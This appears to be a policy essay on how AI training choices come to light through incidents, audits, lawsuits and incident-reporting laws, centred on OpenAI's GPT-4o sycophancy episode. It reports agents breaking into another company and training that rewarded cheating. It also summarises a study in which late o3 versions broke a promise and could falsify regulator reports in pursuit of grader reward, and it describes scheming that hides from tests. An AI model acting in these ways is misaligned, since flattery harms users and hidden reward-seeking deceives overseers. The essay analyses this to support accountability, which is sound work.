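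| OpenAI on Hugging Face, August 2026 | Agents broke into another company | 41 days after Hugging Face disclosed it | Training, impossible tasks and weak security | Partly, through examples of rewarded cheating | Trends within training runs and counts of test tasks | METR and Redwood on behaviour, the security firm CrowdStrike on key findings |

All three accounts that describe a reward come from OpenAI. OpenAI may be more open about training than its competitors, or its training may have caused more public trouble. Six well-known cases are too few to tell, and a developer that traced a fault to a reward but did not disclose it would not appear in the table.

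OpenAI's 2025 postmortem is unusual because it describes a reward, but like other accounts, it does little to prove its explanation. xAI and Anthropic, which had the best causal evidence, were dealing with faults they could switch on and off. None of the three accounts that blame training includes a retraining experiment.

OpenAI has also described problems that outsiders had not run into. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explained why the company had paused employees' access to a model built for long tasks, after the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. In September, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026), the company disclosed six more safety incidents and began a new process for reporting such problems internally. Both disclosures came during a summer when OpenAI was under unusual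 scrutiny or about to be, so they are weak evidence of what it would publish under less scrutiny.

Outside checking of rewards may soon improve. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months and plans to publish a report on training incentives. OpenAI will give Apollo access to relevant training data and to models saved partway through training, which METR and Redwood's brief had not covered.

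Apollo will be able to publish findings that OpenAI dislikes. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals limit what readers can judge. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

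Apollo has agreed to study whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers. This is a different fault from flattery, and a more dangerous one, so even an excellent report could leave the public not knowing whether OpenAI rewards its models for a thumbs-up from users.

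## Whether incidents can be relied on to bring training choices into the open

OpenAI disclosed the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because a faulty model had embarrassed it in public. No law required the company to explain how it had trained the April 25 update, and if users had liked the new version, outsiders would probably never have heard of the reward. Incidents therefore bring some training choices into the open, but whether the public can rely on them depends on which faults lead to an explanation, who writes it, and whether courts or regulators can get the same information when a company stays silent.

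### The case for learning from incidents

The strongest argument for relying on incidents is that they can bring disclosure quickly. Within a week of the release, OpenAI had described its reward signals, its release tests and a decision it regretted. No regulator or court is publicly known to have obtained comparable detail about a reward from a developer.

Other developers could also learn from the postmortem to start testing for sycophancy, to take testers' doubts seriously when a model scores well, and to be suspicious of users' clicks, none of which requires OpenAI's weights. Its explanation of the cause is much less useful, because OpenAI reported no ablation. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether any competitor acted on the postmortem, because competitors don't publish their rewards either.

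Repetition might turn such accounts into a norm, as happened with reports on internet outages. OpenAI's explanation of the goblins was more thorough than its sycophancy postmortem, as one would expect if the company were getting used to the practice. But outage reports became common under easier conditions. Business customers lose money when a service fails and can move to a competitor if nobody explains why, and server faults are easier to confirm than flawed rewards. Complaints from ChatGPT's users could make OpenAI withdraw a model, but few users would leave because the company kept a reward's weight secret. In the best-known cases so far, only OpenAI has described a reward at all, so the practice is at most a habit of one company.

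### What aviation has that AI lacks

The aviation industry learns from its failures without depending on companies to volunteer an explanation. The table compares the American aviation system with OpenAI's position in April 2025.

| | Aviation in the United States | OpenAI in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency. Manufacturers and airlines help establish the facts, but the agency determines the probable cause | OpenAI |
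| What companies must report | Accidents and a list of serious incidents, such as a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody is hurt | Nothing |
| How staff can report problems | Through a confidential scheme run by NASA, with protection from some penalties for unintentional mistakes | Inside the company, or to journalists at some risk to their jobs |
| What evidence survives | Data from flight recorders, which airliners must carry | Whatever the company keeps |
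| Use in court | Nobody may use the agency's finding of probable cause as evidence in a suit for damages | Plaintiffs can quote the company's account |

An independent investigator would have made the most difference. It could have asked for the partly changed versions of GPT-4o and run the missing ablations, or at least had OpenAI run them. It could also have decided how far back to look. OpenAI limited its postmortem to one update, although people had been complaining about the version before it.

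Developers could be required to keep intermediate versions of a model, the answers it wrote during training and the scores those answers received, much as airliners are required to carry flight recorders. Without these records, even a well-funded investigator might be unable to establish the cause of an incident.

Aviation's system has also failed when a manufacturer did not disclose a design choice. Boeing left a new piece of flight-control software, MCAS, out of the pilots' manual for the 737 MAX, and most pilots learned of it only after a crash in October 2018. Disclosure after that crash did not prevent a second one less than five months later.

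A plane crash is also a single event that everyone recognises, whereas flattery is spread over millions of conversations, most of them harmless. Regulators would have to decide how much flattery, or what kind, counts as a serious incident before they could require anyone to report it.

### Failures that nobody notices

Publicity seems to have mattered more than severity in getting OpenAI to explain itself. Its leaders received strange emails from users in March 2025, but the company explained its training only after screenshots of absurd praise had spread across X and Reddit.

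OpenAI acknowledged in its postmortem that for subtle problems, such as changes in tone, "real-world use helps us spot problems". Relying on real-world use is probably unavoidable to some extent, but it works only for faults that users can recognise and dislike. Georgetown Law reported a warning from AI experts that the April flattery was obvious, and that models may develop a more skilful kind that is harder to detect. Users who don't notice such flattery won't complain about it, and some will click thumbs-up.

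The extreme case is scheming, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend and hides them, for example by behaving well whenever it seems to be under test. Its answers would look fine to users and testers, so users would have no reason to post screenshots or complain. The public would find out only if the model eventually did something an outsider could see. The Hugging Face attack came to light in roughly this way, since the victim disclosed it first.

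Relying on incidents also distorts what outsiders learn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training has introduced 20 faults into a company's models. Users notice eight, complain loudly about three and get an explanation for one. Outsiders have an explanation for only one fault in 20, and it is an unusually visible one. They might reasonably conclude that bad rewards mostly produce annoying personalities. More incidents of the same kind would not correct that impression, because a fault that a model hides would never cause one.

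### A training effect disclosed without an outcry

Developers can disclose how training affects their models without waiting for a scandal. In July 2026, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning had made unfinished versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, more responsive to whatever the models believed would earn a high score (Højmark, Scheurer et al., *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

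They call this tendency reward-seeking and define it as how strongly a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. It is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards the behaviour the developer intended, a model that aims for a high score acts the same as one that does what the developer intended.

To tell them apart, the researchers gave copies of the model false beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. The documents covered only what the grader and the leadership preferred, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. The researchers then compared the two:

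gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it and leadership opposes it − rate when leadership favours it and the grader opposes it

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers needed the grader's preferences to conflict with users' because a model that learns only that its grader likes something may infer that users like it too, and do it for the users' sake.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then complete its programming task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

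| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version would look trustworthy in any test where it expected a reward for honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result. The researchers also taught copies of four successive versions that the grader preferred some harmless style of programming, such as single rather than double quotation marks. The later versions followed the grader more than the earlier ones did, on average across 14 tests. Much less changed in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

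These results have several limitations. The versions came from a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The increase was clear on some programming tests and uncertain on others. In the promise test, the early version broke its promise less often after either set of documents than before, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty. When the researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, it usually identified the right one, but on three of four tests it wrongly suggested that a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

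Even so, the study provides far better evidence about an effect of training than OpenAI's postmortem did, and users would have had little chance of noticing that effect. The study also cannot have been a hurried response to the Hugging Face attack of the same month, since the style tests alone required 144 separately trained copies.

The paper is less informative about causes. The researchers measured what training had done but did not identify which rewards were responsible, whereas OpenAI's postmortem named a reward without measuring its effect. The paper also appeared 15 months after OpenAI released o3, and Apollo could do the work only because OpenAI gave it access to unreleased versions. If OpenAI had refused access or decided against publishing, nobody outside the company would have known what information was missing.

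### What the lawsuits allege about GPT-4o's design

Courts can compel a company to hand over documents, so lawsuits might uncover what OpenAI left out. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) covers 12 cases that a California court is handling together in San Francisco (The Decoder had counted 13). The plaintiffs' motion described eight of them, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 more complaints from two days in October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general.

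One California complaint shows how plaintiffs use OpenAI's own words. Tech Justice Law and another firm filed it for Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder and survived a suicide attempt in late March 2025. His lawyers allege that GPT-4o had affirmed his belief that he was Jesus Christ for weeks. They blame its memory, human-like language and sycophancy, which they say OpenAI designed to win users' trust and keep them talking.

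As support, the lawyers quote OpenAI's post of 29 April, where the company wrote that GPT-4o had "skewed" towards "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers. They present this as an admission about the product Lines had used, but OpenAI was describing the 25 April update, which it released about four weeks after his suicide attempt.

The thumbs reward would not help the plaintiff's lawyers much either, if OpenAI first used it in that update. They most need to know how the company trained the February and March versions. OpenAI has never explained this, and its account covers only the one bad release.

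The Florida Attorney General (2026) sued OpenAI in June and quoted the same sentence, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. The eight states that followed in October mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. Bernard and Hendrix explain that these states treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement. Arizona's attorney general came closest to a claim about rewards when she referred to "a trained tendency toward agreement" in a press release quoted by RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026).

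According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. No court has yet ruled on whether the states' allegations are true.

Reward design matters more in the private cases than in the states' cases. Under California law, a product can be defective if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits, and Lines's lawyers argue that safer designs were feasible. A version of GPT-4o trained with less weight on users' approval would be an obvious candidate. The lawyers also cite a California statute that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously, which should keep attention on the developer's choices. A state can win a deception case by showing that OpenAI's public claims were misleading, without finding out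 what the company rewarded. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) lists remedies including penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT operates, but not publication of its rewards.

### Whether discovery has revealed the rewards

As far as is publicly known, discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, has not yet revealed how OpenAI designed GPT-4o's rewards. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

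The copyright case brought by the New York Times and other news organisations shows the kind of evidence discovery can produce. In September 2026, nearly three years after the Times sued, the court released previously redacted parts of a filing. They included a remark by Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that OpenAI's products were "largely substitutive" for publishers' work, according to Arab News' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives’ quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense*. No company would volunteer a statement like that. An equally frank message about why OpenAI approved HH would be better evidence of its reasons than any blog post.

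Discovery can also fail. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the news organisations asked the judge to penalise OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing for two years that it had tools for searching its training data. If they are right, their lawyers lost two years because they did not know what to ask for.

A lawyer suing OpenAI could use the postmortem to request documents on the "primary reward signal" and the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with the results of the A/B test. The public might still see none of this, because companies usually hand over trade secrets under a confidentiality order, and a case could settle before anyone presents them in open court.

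### Whether lawsuits discourage candour

Lines's complaint would give any company lawyer reasons to publish less. GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's deliberately difficult test on delusions and mania. Tech Justice Law infers from this score that a different model, GPT-4o, was probably giving unsafe or undesirable answers in 73% of such cases.

OpenAI also disclosed that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The lawyers convert this into roughly 800,000 people out of 800 million users, when the correct figure is 560,000. The correct figure is still alarming, but a company may prefer not to release any statistics if it expects them to be misread in court.

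The evidence that lawsuits have made OpenAI disclose less is mixed. The company published a sycophancy score for GPT-5 in early August 2025. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, whose case is among those in San Francisco, sued later that month, and the safety sections of the 2026 system cards contain no such score. The lawsuits may explain the omission, but OpenAI may instead have moved on to tests it considered more important. It also published the embarrassing 27% figure two months after the Raines sued.

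The company's report on the Hugging Face attack is further evidence against a general retreat. OpenAI admitted in August 2026 that it had rewarded cheating, and within two months the states were citing its admissions about the incident, Bernard and Hendrix report. Iowa also brought a separate claim over the testing of AI agents. OpenAI must have expected something like this and published anyway, though it had little choice after agents under its control broke into another company.

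Lawsuits therefore probably affect what OpenAI is candid about more than how candid it is overall. The company is unlikely to be sued over something as harmless as goblins. Lawsuits are most likely to discourage the accounts that would be most useful, those in which a company suspects that one of its rewards contributed to an injury.

The law could reduce this risk. California already bars plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, so that companies aren't punished for making them. However, the state's supreme court held in 1974 that this protection does not cover strict liability for defective products, the basis of Lines's first two claims. Aviation's rule is a better model because it keeps the investigators' conclusion about cause out of damages suits but leaves the underlying facts available to injured people. A similar rule for AI would protect an honest analysis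 of a bad reward while leaving the training records available.

### What regulators have asked for

In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other chatbot developers about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for safety tests before release, independent audits that auditors could publish without the company's approval, and notices to users who had received harmful answers. Georgetown Law had asked OpenAI about such notices five months earlier. Such an audit could show that a model flatters people, but auditors would need access to training data to find out why.

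A letter can't compel a company to answer, but it can be a warning. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that attorneys general had moved from inquiries to enforcement by May 2026, beginning with Kentucky's suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies. By the end of October, nine states had sued OpenAI.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has stronger powers because it can order companies to answer questions and produce documents. In September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Investigators could demand a list of every reward signal and its weight. But the FTC generally keeps what companies submit confidential unless it brings a case or publishes a report, so the public might learn nothing about training even from a thorough inquiry.

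### Whether reporting laws would have covered April 2025

Since the rollback, California, New York and the European Union have introduced rules that require developers to report some AI incidents. Even if these rules had applied to OpenAI in April 2025, they would probably not have covered the flattering update.

| Rules | Incidents that developers must report | Would the April 25 update have counted? | Who receives the report |
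|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; theft of a model's weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | No | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly the same | No | The state |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI | Death or serious harm to someone's health, including mental health, among others | Only if its answers had led to such harm | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |

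California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. Bad advice to many separate people does not fit that definition, even if the total harm is large. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and GPT-4o may have used fewer.

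SB 53 is more useful when a model schemes. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. This covers some failures that would never cause a public outcry. But the developer has to detect the deception first, and the public would not see the report, because California exempts these reports from its public records law and plans to publish only an anonymised annual summary.

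The European definition is broader, but a week of worldwide complaints about flattery would still not have required a report unless the model had seriously harmed someone. A case like Lines's, which attracted no attention at the time, could have required one if it had happened in Europe under the current rules and the developer had established a link to the model. The developer would also have had to analyse the root cause, which is close to what OpenAI's postmortem lacked, but would have sent that analysis to officials.

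The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their main design choices, whether or not an incident occurs. Under Annex XI, these include what the model is "designed to optimise for". Full documentation of GPT-4o would have had to mention users' approval. The duty began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to document models that were already on the market, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT long before then.

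Only the AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation, and they must protect any trade secrets in it. Users and independent researchers have no right to read it. Developers must give separate information to companies that build on their models, but it does not have to include what the model was optimised for.

The answer may not be very detailed either, because developers give only a general description of the training process on the form that accompanies the EU's code of practice. A developer could write that it had trained its model on human preferences to make it more helpful. That would be true of almost every chatbot, and an official would have to ask again to learn whose preferences were used and how much weight they carried.
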